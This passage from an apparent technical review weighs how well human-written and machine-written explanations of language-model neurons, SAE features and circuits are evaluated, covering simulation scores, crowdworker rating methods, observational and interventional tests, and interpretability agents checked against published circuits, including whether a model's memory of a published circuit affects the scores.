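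The study's automated part shows why a reader test needs something to compare the descriptions with. MedGemma also predicted activations from its own descriptions, from raw example texts, and from lists of words unusually common in the activating texts. A word-counting formula produced the lists without any language model. On the medical collection used for training, MedGemma's predictions had an average correlation with the correct answers of 0.440 with the descriptions and 0.439 with the word lists.

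The written descriptions therefore added almost nothing for this predictor. They might have helped doctors more, or doctors might have done just as well with "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts". The doctors saw only the written descriptions, so we can't tell which from their 27 correct answers.

### Ranking methods with crowdworkers

Most earlier tests with crowdworkers measured only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), apparently an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, introduced a stricter crowdworker test. Raters decide whether a concept is present in an image. The score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations across the whole set of images, so a description loses points for being too broad as well as too narrow.

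Doing this for every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron, with three raters per image. A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare and the sample might contain no examples. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore show raters mainly the images that matter most to the correlation. They estimate which ones these are from the neuron's activations and from the guesses of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then correct for the uneven sampling:

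$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is the raters' label, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new method chooses image $i$ with probability $q_i$, and plain random sampling chooses it with probability $p_i$. An image that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. In tests, the new method needed a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

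Raters also make mistakes, and when a concept is rare, their wrong labels can outnumber their correct ones. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13%. If 10 out of 1,000 images show a lizard, a rater who labels all 1,000 at that error rate would correctly mark about nine lizard images and wrongly mark about 129 others.

Majority voting helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is really present. If $a$ of $m$ raters say yes, $\eta$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability before anyone has looked, then

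$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}\,\pi + \eta^a\,(1-\eta)^{m-a}\,(1-\pi)}$$

With an error rate of 13% and a starting probability of 1%, two yes votes out of three give only a 6% probability that the concept is present, although a majority vote would have counted it as present. Three yes votes give 75%. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together, the two changes cut the study's cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

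Linear Explanations performed best overall, ahead of MAIA and another recent method based on language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The raters weren't asked which description they preferred, so a description couldn't win just by sounding convincing.

The test may still favor simple descriptions, because the raters aren't specialists. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a lizard, but descriptions that have several conditions or name an abstract pattern are harder to check. The 13% error rate came from five neurons with clear concepts, so raters probably make more mistakes on complicated concepts. Those mistakes would lower the measured correlation even if the description were right.

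SigLIP could also give one method an advantage. One version of Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP's labels, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider using SigLIP's guess as the starting probability in Bayes' rule. The final labels would then depend partly on the model that this version learned from. For example, if SigLIP's guess were 50% instead of 1%, two yes votes out of three would give a probability of 87% instead of 6%.

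The ranking compares only automated methods, so it doesn't show that Linear Explanations would beat human experts. Linear Explanations beat MAIA, and MAIA roughly matched the experts in MAIA's expert comparison, but the two studies used different neurons, scores and versions of MAIA. The experts' descriptions could also have done better than MAIA's on the new test, especially if raters found them easier to apply.

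### What a human control would add

A reader test comes closer to the practical purpose of a description than a simulation score does, because wording that helps only a language model would be of little use to the annotators. If they pick the right text 87% of the time, the descriptions contain some accurate information about when those features are active, and people can use it.

But a reader's success doesn't show whether a person could have written a better description. SAEExplainer's score of 43.67 correct answers out of 50 would be a loss if human-written descriptions of the same features had led the same annotators to 47, and a clear win if they had led to 38. The result from He and colleagues is compatible with both. Results from different reader tests can't show which is right either, because accuracy depends on the features, the readers and how similar the texts are.

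A test that could rank machines against people would have several people and a machine describe the same randomly chosen features, using the same exemplars and number of attempts. Readers who didn't know who or what wrote each description would then apply it to new texts, including ones that activate the feature only weakly. Some readers would instead get a word list or a description of a different feature, to show how well they did without a good description.

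Such a test would also need about 570 independent judgments of each set of descriptions, compared with the 150 that He and colleagues collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between SAEExplainer and Claude. Researchers could collect these fairly cheaply from ordinary readers. Getting skilled people to describe enough features would probably cost more.

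## Does a higher score mean a better understanding of the neuron?

A higher simulation score means a description better predicts when a neuron is active, mainly on the texts that activate it most. It doesn't establish that the description holds for other texts, or that it captures what the neuron does in the model. Researchers who tested high-scoring machine-written descriptions more strictly found that they made many errors on other texts and gave little information about the neurons' effects. They didn't test human-written descriptions the same way, so those might have done no better.

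### Four things a description might let a reader do

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a feature whose strongest inputs include "a full out bidding war" and "only way Amazon wins this game". Raising its activation pushes the model towards the word "war", in several languages. A description of this feature might let a reader do any of the following:

- **Predict it on its strongest inputs.** The reader could tell that a text about a bidding war will activate the feature more than a recipe will.
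- **Predict it across its whole range.** The reader could also tell whether the feature is weakly active on a report of a house auction, or silent on a report of a real battle.
- **Predict what changing it does to the output.** The reader could tell that raising the activation will make the model write about war.
- **Say how the model computes and uses it.** The reader could name the earlier components that activate the feature and the later ones that depend on it.

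Labelling fluency is skill at writing a phrase that fits the displayed exemplars and scores well, whether or not the phrase explains the neuron's role. It requires little more than the ability to predict which inputs activate the neuron most strongly. The other three abilities depend on facts that the exemplars may not contain.

The comparisons between people and machines mostly tested predictions on the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly. OpenAI scored each description on five strongly activating texts and five random ones. EleutherAI's test also covered weaker activations but included few near misses. The MAIA study tested only images suggested by the descriptions.

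None of these scores measures whether a reader could predict a neuron's effect on the output or explain how the network computes it. Even OpenAI's ablation score, which involves GPT-2's output, can be high for a description that omits the neuron's effect on that output.

### Does the neuron respond to all days of the week, and only to them?

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their observational test treats a description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that fit it and on no others. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's announcement had put the number of such neurons at just over 1,000.)

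For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote a sentence around each one. If the description was right, all these sentences should activate the neuron. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the description. They checked the material by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

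On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, so precision was 0.64. Only 50% of the texts that activated the neurons fitted the descriptions, so recall was 0.50. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.50}{0.64 + 0.50} \approx 0.56$$

One of the 300 descriptions was "days of the week". The neuron it described was active on days of the week when they followed the word "on", but also on "Google" and "Facebook" in the same position. It was often inactive on days that didn't follow "on". The table combines these patterns with Huang and colleagues' example sentences for this description.

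| Text | Prediction from "days of the week" | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A day of the week after "on" | Active | Active |
| "I have a music class every Wednesday evening" | Active | Active |
| "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery…" | Active | Inactive |
| "on Google" | Inactive | Active |
| "on Facebook" | Inactive | Active |
| "Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence…" | Inactive | Active |

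In these six cases, the description has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/5, which gives an F1 score of 0.50. These illustrative cases don't represent the neuron's behavior on ordinary text, but they show that GPT-4 found a real pattern and missed much of the neuron's other activity. "Words after 'on'" wouldn't be a complete description either, because the neuron was also active in the sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia.

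The description could still get a high simulation score because the test probably contained none of the difficult cases. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but not on "2001", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Its precision is only 0.5 if the test covers both years equally. In simulation, the mistake shows only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is

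$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

So 99.5% of the time, this wrong description would lose nothing for its mistake.

Many of the errors went beyond a missing condition. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced "negligible impact" with "drastic impact", and made similar changes in other sentences, the activations stayed about as high. They found at least six such cases among 100 descriptions with errors of omission. More often, the neuron was active on texts that were unrelated to the description but seemed to share some other theme, as a polysemantic neuron would be.

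Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Such a phrase can fit almost any exemplar about food, but a reader can't use it to predict with confidence whether the neuron responds to lasagna.

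The observational test may be too strict, because it counts any activation above zero as active, however weak. Some of the errors may therefore have little effect on the model's behavior. But the low precision is harder to attribute to this threshold, because about a third of the texts that should have activated the neurons, according to the explanations, didn't activate them at all.

### Which scoring methods miss a bad description?

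The choice of texts had hidden the errors that Huang and colleagues found. Oikarinen and colleagues showed which scoring methods share this weakness by altering a concept's correct labels. They deleted half of the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and added random labels until there were twice the original number to imitate one that is too broad.

A fall in the score counted only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell, averaged over several image and language models.

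| Scoring method | Score fell when the description became too narrow | Score fell when it became too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Several of the methods that failed are used in this field. OpenAI and Transluce used correlation on top-and-random texts. Neuronpedia uses balanced accuracy for fuzzing. The test of MAIA against human experts used a version of mean activation difference, which compares a neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the description with its average on the rest.

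Most of the failures happen because neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and a description picks out those 100 plus another 100 on which the neuron is inactive. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation on all the texts falls from 1 to about 0.71. But the description is right about 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive texts, so balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995. In a sample of the 25 texts that activate the neuron most and 25 random ones, there is a 97.5% chance that none of the 100 wrongly chosen texts appears, in which case the correlation stays at 1.

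Random labels only crudely imitate bad descriptions, because real ones are wrong in systematic ways, such as "animals" for a neuron that is active only on dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the broad test with real categories of this kind and got nearly the same results. They also tested the scoring methods on neurons with a known function to see how reliably each method ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

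These weaknesses favor broader descriptions, whether a human or a machine wrote them. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad, so a better test might have widened the contractors' lead. In Transluce's published example about reinforcement learning, however, the human expert's description was broader. No one has reported whether that was typical of the 100 neurons compared.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the Transluce pipeline's descriptions don't represent a neuron's full behavior, because most of the scoring texts were top exemplars. They sometimes found that the behavior they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. A label like that may be accurate for the exemplars but still mislead someone who finds the neuron active in an ordinary conversation.

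A description could score well with their fine-tuned simulator even if its wording means little to people, so they suggest training a simulator on the activations that people predict from a description. This would tie the score more closely to what a human reader can do with the description.

### What happens when researchers change the neuron?

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response. Huang and colleagues therefore ran an interventional test, in which they copied activations from one run of GPT-2 XL into another. In their example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", but a neuron described as responding to years has its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If this neuron carries the year to the rest of the model, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't have that role in this task.

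They used groups of neurons with similar descriptions, because a network tends to spread a concept over many neurons. The groups covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and had about 80,000 descriptions in all. Each concept had two tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. For each task, they made 256 pairs of inputs and counted how often copying the activations produced the expected change.

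They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to change: using GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, picking at random, and measuring which neurons were most active on words for the concept and least active on other words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones. They did better only on numbers, and even there they were far behind the neurons chosen by measurement.

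Some groups of neurons did have the expected effects, but GPT-4's descriptions were little help in finding them. The measured neurons had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose them using the test inputs. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior in the expected way, so even a perfect description of one neuron might have failed this test.

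### Descriptions built from inputs and from outputs

If exemplars contain little information about a neuron's effects, a description writer could look at the effects directly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on exemplars with two kinds based on outputs. One uses vocabulary projection, which starts from the direction $v$ that corresponds to a feature in the model's internal state:

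$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token, and LayerNorm rescales the direction before this step. The largest numbers in $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. GPT-4o-mini receives the tokens with the largest and smallest numbers and writes a description. The other method, token change, raises the feature's activation on 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most.

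The study covered SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, as well as 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The input test was the one described earlier for Transluce's descriptions, in which a model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't.

For the output test, the researchers fixed the feature's activation at four unusual levels, two positive and two negative, and at each level had the model continue three short openings, such as "I think". This gave a set of 12 short texts. They made two more sets in the same way with randomly chosen features. A language model read the description and had to pick the set that matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

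The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test.

| Basis of the description | Gemma-2 SAE features, main internal state | Gemma-2 SAE features, feed-forward layers | Llama-3.1 SAE features, main internal state | Llama-3.1-Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
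| Exemplars, Transluce's pipeline | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

The input results for neurons and SAE features aren't directly comparable. An SAE feature is inactive on most texts, and if it is inactive on all ten sentences, its description fails. A neuron almost always has some activation, so even a useless description would pass about half the time.

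Transluce's descriptions are the most relevant here because they are the kind that outscored a human expert. They did well on the input test but passed the output test only 39% of the time. If the judge guessed whenever a description didn't help, the descriptions led it to the right choice for only about 9% of neurons, compared with about 19% for vocabulary projection.

Choosing descriptions by their simulation scores seems to have helped little on the output test. Transluce's descriptions beat the single-attempt ones by 2.1 percentage points, but each group's result has a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

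Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and even the best method in the table passed it for only 45.8% of the neurons. A single neuron may change the output too little for any description to match the resulting text. Forcing a stronger change doesn't solve this, because the text can break down. For example, a feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" over and over when it was set to a higher level.

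Descriptions based on exemplars also sometimes did better on outputs than the study's overall conclusion suggests. For the Llama-3.1 SAE features, they passed the output test 71.8% of the time, ahead of vocabulary projection and level with token change. Many of these features probably promote the same kind of word that activates them, so a description of the inputs also fits the outputs.

By contrast, suppose the "bidding war" feature is described as "bidding and offers in a competitive context". A model might write "Three firms submitted rival offers for the airline" as an activating sentence and something about gardening as a neutral one. The feature should be more active on the first, so the description passes the input test. But when the researchers raise the activation, the model containing the feature writes about war. A judge looking for text about bids finds none and may well pick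 another set.

The description "war" could have the opposite problem. It would match the steered texts, but a sentence about soldiers crossing a river might not activate a feature that responds mainly to business and social conflict. A good description would need to cover both what activates the feature and how the feature affects outputs. In the study, giving GPT-4o-mini both kinds of evidence usually improved the results. On the Gemma-2 features in the first column, the pass rates were 10 points higher on inputs and nearly 16 points higher on outputs than with exemplars alone.

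The comparisons with people didn't provide this kind of evidence. Transluce gave its expert and its explainer only exemplars, and MAIA's tools measured how images affected a neuron but not how the neuron affected the model. Neither the people nor the automated systems could have been expected to describe a neuron's effect on the output well. Tests of this effect are also less common than simulation scores. In their 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that used simulation scores and three that tested a feature's effect on the output.

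### From effects to mechanisms

A correct description of a feature's inputs and outputs doesn't explain how the model computes it. For example, "active on business conflicts, promotes 'war'" doesn't show which earlier components detect the conflict, or whether later ones use the result for anything besides choosing the next word. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions cover what a neuron represents, not how the model reaches its decisions. They think the descriptions could be used in building a causal account, but other methods would have to supply that account.

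A short phrase may be the wrong format for such an account. Choi and colleagues suggest structured causal models, which describe how one part of a system affects another. Huang and colleagues suggest programming languages, because a program has a definite meaning, unlike a phrase such as "related to". Either format would be harder for a casual reader to use but would give a scorer something more exact to test.

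### What a simulation score does measure

Despite these objections, simulation scores are useful because they test whether a description predicts activations, and a description that merely sounds good can fail. In the Transluce study, the plausible-sounding "mentions of stability, reliability or quality" scored close to zero for the "ab" neuron. Even in the stricter observational test, GPT-4's descriptions had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0 when the same descriptions were paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained true information about the neurons, though less than their simulation scores suggested.

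In the interventional test, the neurons that changed GPT-2's answers most were the ones whose measured activations followed the concept most closely. Knowing precisely when neurons were active therefore helped to find the ones that mattered, and a more accurate description might have helped too. For some purposes, predicting activations is the only aim. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of most neuron explanations as approximating how inputs determine activations, so a description that does this well has succeeded even if it doesn't mention the output.

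The same objections apply to human-written labels. A person who sees 20 passages with "on Monday" and "on Friday" might write "days of the week". Transluce's expert also revised descriptions to raise their simulation scores, which rewards fluent labelling by people as much as by machines. People may be more likely to suspect that the word "on" matters, or to recognise a misleading exemplar, but this is an untested guess.

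None of the stricter tests described here included human-written descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested ones written by GPT-4o-mini or Transluce's version of it. In the latter study, six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 features for how well they matched the inputs and outputs. The students preferred exemplar-based descriptions for inputs and projection-based ones for outputs, in line with the automated tests.

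Transluce's expert has described 100 neurons, so researchers with access to those descriptions could run both kinds of test on them. The output test would probably be inconclusive, because with 100 neurons a pass rate of 39% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points and would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The observational test should be more informative, because it uses many texts to give each description a score between 0 and 1. It could show whether the machine's lead of 0.06 in simulation persists when the texts include cases like "on Google" and "Thursday is usually reserved".

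## Do AI agents match published human explanations of circuits?

AI agents often assign a circuit component the same role as the published explanation does, but not reliably, and a match doesn't show that the agent worked out the role itself. In a March 2026 study, an agent that designed its own experiments agreed with published explanations no better than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The study also found doubtful labels in the human explanations and evidence that the model had memorized at least one of the answers.

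### What a circuit explanation has to say

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. A circuit is the set of components that carry out a task, and most of the components in this circuit are attention heads. At each token, an attention head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them.

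Kevin Wang and colleagues published an account of this circuit in 2022. Simplified, it has four steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Duplicate-token heads do this directly, while induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads, which copy from one token to the next.
2. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence.
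4. Negative name-mover heads push against the copied name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

A neuron description can be useful even if it covers only what activates the neuron, but a description of an S-inhibition head has to cover what the head receives from earlier heads and how it affects later ones. Researchers usually establish this by changing a head's output and measuring the effect. They also have to decide which heads do the same job. This work is slow, and Tan, Kabir and colleagues say in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours to draw a safety-relevant conclusion from one kind of circuit diagram.

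### The agent and its judge

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that researchers had already located. Like MAIA, the earlier agent for image models, it plans its own experiments. It receives 20 example prompts, one component to study and the token position where that component matters. It can then use three main tools:

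- **Attention patterns** show which tokens a head attends to.
- **The logit lens** converts a component's output into the next-token predictions that it favors.
- **Activation patching** replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, to see how the model's answer changes.

After each round of results, the agent proposes several hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by function, based on the agent's descriptions.

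Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published analyses:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 2 |
| Acronyms: completing "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
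| Colored objects: finding the color of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking: finding which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

This is replication-based evaluation, which judges an AI system's explanation by how closely it agrees with one that human researchers have published. GPT-5 receives an explanation from the agent and picks the published description that fits it best. The study uses three metrics:

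- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose individual explanations GPT-5 matches to the right published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same test to the agent's descriptions of whole groups.
- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the most favorable way, then counts the components that fall in corresponding groups.

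Suppose the agent forms $m$ groups, and group $j$ has $n_j$ components, of which $r_j$ belong to the published group that GPT-5 chose for it. The second metric is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1}+\frac{r_2}{n_2}+\dots+\frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

For example, the agent might group the three name movers with one negative name mover and describe the group as "copies the recipient's name". If GPT-5 matches that description to the name movers, the group scores 3/4.

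Haklay and colleagues report the accuracies in charts and describe them as relatively high but usually short of a perfect match. They call the agent "competitive", but they didn't have a second team of researchers explain the same circuits, so there is no figure for how closely two groups of experts would agree.

High accuracy is also easier to reach than it sounds. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a system that assigned that group's role to every head would score 63% on the first metric. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the feed-forward layers, so a system could reproduce the grouping perfectly by sorting the components by type.

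The token positions also help, because Claude groups the components at each position separately. In the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit, heads from different published groups often work at different positions, so sorting the 18 heads by position alone would put 10 of them in the right group, an assignment accuracy of 56% before any experiment.

### More freedom, same score

In the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 received the output of the same tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen replacement prompts for the patching. It had to explain each component from this output in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues ran both systems' component analyses three times and grouped each analysis's results five times. The agent did about as well as the baseline.

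A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents*, reports a similar tie between an agent and EleutherAI's delphi pipeline on SAE features, with human experts scoring below both.

The tie could mean that the agent learned little from its extra experiments, or that the metrics couldn't measure what it learned. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The agent tried prompts such as "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to", in which both people do something, and others in which a company sends a proposal to a client. It concluded from tests like these that head 9 in layer 9 (9.9), a published name mover, responds to human names but not to companies. That detail doesn't improve the agent's score when GPT-5 only has to choose among six published descriptions.

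Having GPT-5 choose among six roles can also hide a mistake in the agent's description. The agent's final description of head 9.9 says that the head finds the recipient by attending to the person who isn't acting. In the published account, other heads determine which name to avoid, and the name mover mostly copies the remaining name. The agent studied each head separately and attributed to this head work that the circuit divides among several. GPT-5 could still match the description to the name movers because none of the other five roles is as close.

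Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to revise and test its ideas as a major advantage that researchers can't detect by comparing final answers. It is an advantage in principle, since a researcher can inspect and repeat the experiments, but their results don't show that this ability led to more accurate explanations.

### When the published account is doubtful

Some disagreements may arise because the published explanation is wrong. In Pythia-160M, researchers had labeled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

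This weakens the label but doesn't refute it. In all but very short passages, a head that attended to earlier tokens at random would attend to the previous one far less often than that. The published label also describes what the head does in sentences about Mary and John, where it might behave more consistently than in the ordinary text of the Pile.

The published account of the entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. The circuit's prompts list objects in boxes and end with something like "Box Z contains the". The account describes 40 "value fetcher" heads that are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of examples and head 14.13 in only 2%. For head 24.5, the logit lens showed a wrong object from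 the prompt as the top prediction in 66% of examples.

The causal test gave less reason for doubt. If a head helps the model find the right object, replacing its output shouldn't make the right answer more likely. For each of the 40 heads, the replacement raised the correct object's probability by at least 1% in at most 18% of examples. Many of these heads may therefore contribute to the answer in a way that the term "value fetcher" describes badly.

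Haklay, Prakash and two of their coauthors also wrote the original entity-tracking analysis, so they had no obvious motive to find fault with it. They say their systems' interpretations were sometimes more accurate than the published ones. The tests they report cast doubt on the published labels, but they report no similar tests of the systems' alternative descriptions.

These errors by the researchers distort the scores in both directions, and an agent would have to repeat them to get a perfect score. For example, an agent will probably lose a point if it correctly reports that head 14.13 rarely attends to the right object, and will gain one if it assigns the head the usual role.

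### Could Claude recite the answer?

The indirect-object circuit is among the best-known results in the field, and Claude Opus 4.1 could describe it without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked the model, without web access, to list the circuit's heads and their roles. It listed, by layer and number, all 16 heads in five of the six published groups. It also wrongly listed two heads as duplicate-token heads.

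GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It correctly identified two of the name movers, but it listed head 7.6 as an S-inhibition head, which the published account does not, and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. Its recall could still affect the scores, because the agent's descriptions begin with phrases like "Layer 9, Head 9". Unless the researchers removed these, GPT-5 could have used the head's number to find the right group.

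Claude could recite nearly all of the published account on request, yet neither system reproduced it perfectly. Claude's memory of the account would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. One exception was the single-pass system's description of head 9.9 as having a "name mover" pattern.

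Claude can also guess how a circuit works. It said that it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but when asked how such a circuit might work, it suggested that early heads link objects to boxes and later heads look up the box in the question and copy its contents. Haklay and colleagues found this broadly consistent with the published account. Claude placed the retrieval in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29, but GPT-5 judged only the heads' roles, not their layers.

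The agent's instructions may have made guessing easier because they include testing whether each head carries positional information or the identity of a word, a distinction central to several of the published accounts. A researcher exploring an unknown circuit wouldn't necessarily know to look for that distinction.

### The noise test

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned. They shuffled each result at random, then mixed the shuffled version with the original:

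$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The results are intact at $\alpha = 0$ and fully scrambled at $\alpha = 1$. If Claude were reproducing the circuit from memory, the noise should make little difference. On the GPT-2 indirect-object task, both systems' accuracy changed little as $\alpha$ rose to about 0.7, then fell sharply.

The sharp fall rules out the idea that Claude ignored the experiments and relied only on memory. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because a lot of noise can leave the pattern readable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "Mary" 0.80 of its attention and each of ten other tokens 0.02. Shuffling moves the 0.80 to a random token. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the average attention over many prompts will be about as follows:

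| Noise level $\alpha$ | Attention to the recipient's name | Attention to each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At 0.7, the recipient's name still gets more than four times as much attention as any other token. An agent with no memory of the circuit could find the pattern by comparing prompts, so steady accuracy up to 0.7 doesn't show that the agent relied on memory.

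Claude could have relied partly on memory even if its accuracy fell at high noise. It may have needed the experiments to decide which of the roles it remembered fitted a given attention head. It was also told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed misleading evidence even when it could have recalled the right answer.

Renumbering the heads would test more directly whether an agent relies on remembered head numbers or on the evidence. If the researchers presented head 9.9 as head 4.2, with its real results, only an agent that relied on memory would go wrong.

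### Circuits that aren't in the literature

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem and the doubtful labels by using circuits with a known answer. Each circuit began as a short program, such as one that takes a list of letters and computes what fraction so far are "x". An existing method turns the program into a small transformer, then retrains the transformer so that its weights look more natural while each component keeps its assigned function. The benchmark has 84 of these circuits, with 163 components, and leaves out two versions of the indirect-object task because models might remember the answer.

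The agent in this study observes a component, proposes a role and tests it by intervening on the component. The best models chose the right role from five categories for 79% of components. That is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common category would get 44%. The best models also described the overall task correctly for 83% of circuits. Free-text descriptions of the components were weaker, with the best model averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

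Experiments helped more here than in the comparison with published circuits. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, accuracy on the overall task fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell by only three points with GPT-5.4, perhaps because barely half of that model's attempts to run code succeeded.

But checking an agent's answer against a known one doesn't show how the agent reached it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the fixed sequence of stages. It identified the overall task as often as their own agent did. In 12 cases it observed the model without intervening, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

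The study also included a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. The circuit's discoverers published it after the agents' reported training cutoffs. Three people compared the agents' descriptions with the researchers' reference roles for its ten components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output correlated with the answer.

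No one in this study wrote competing explanations, so it can't show whether an expert with the same tools would have done better. However, the study shows that a model that succeeds on small, tidy circuits may not succeed on a real one.

### Grouping heads by swapping them

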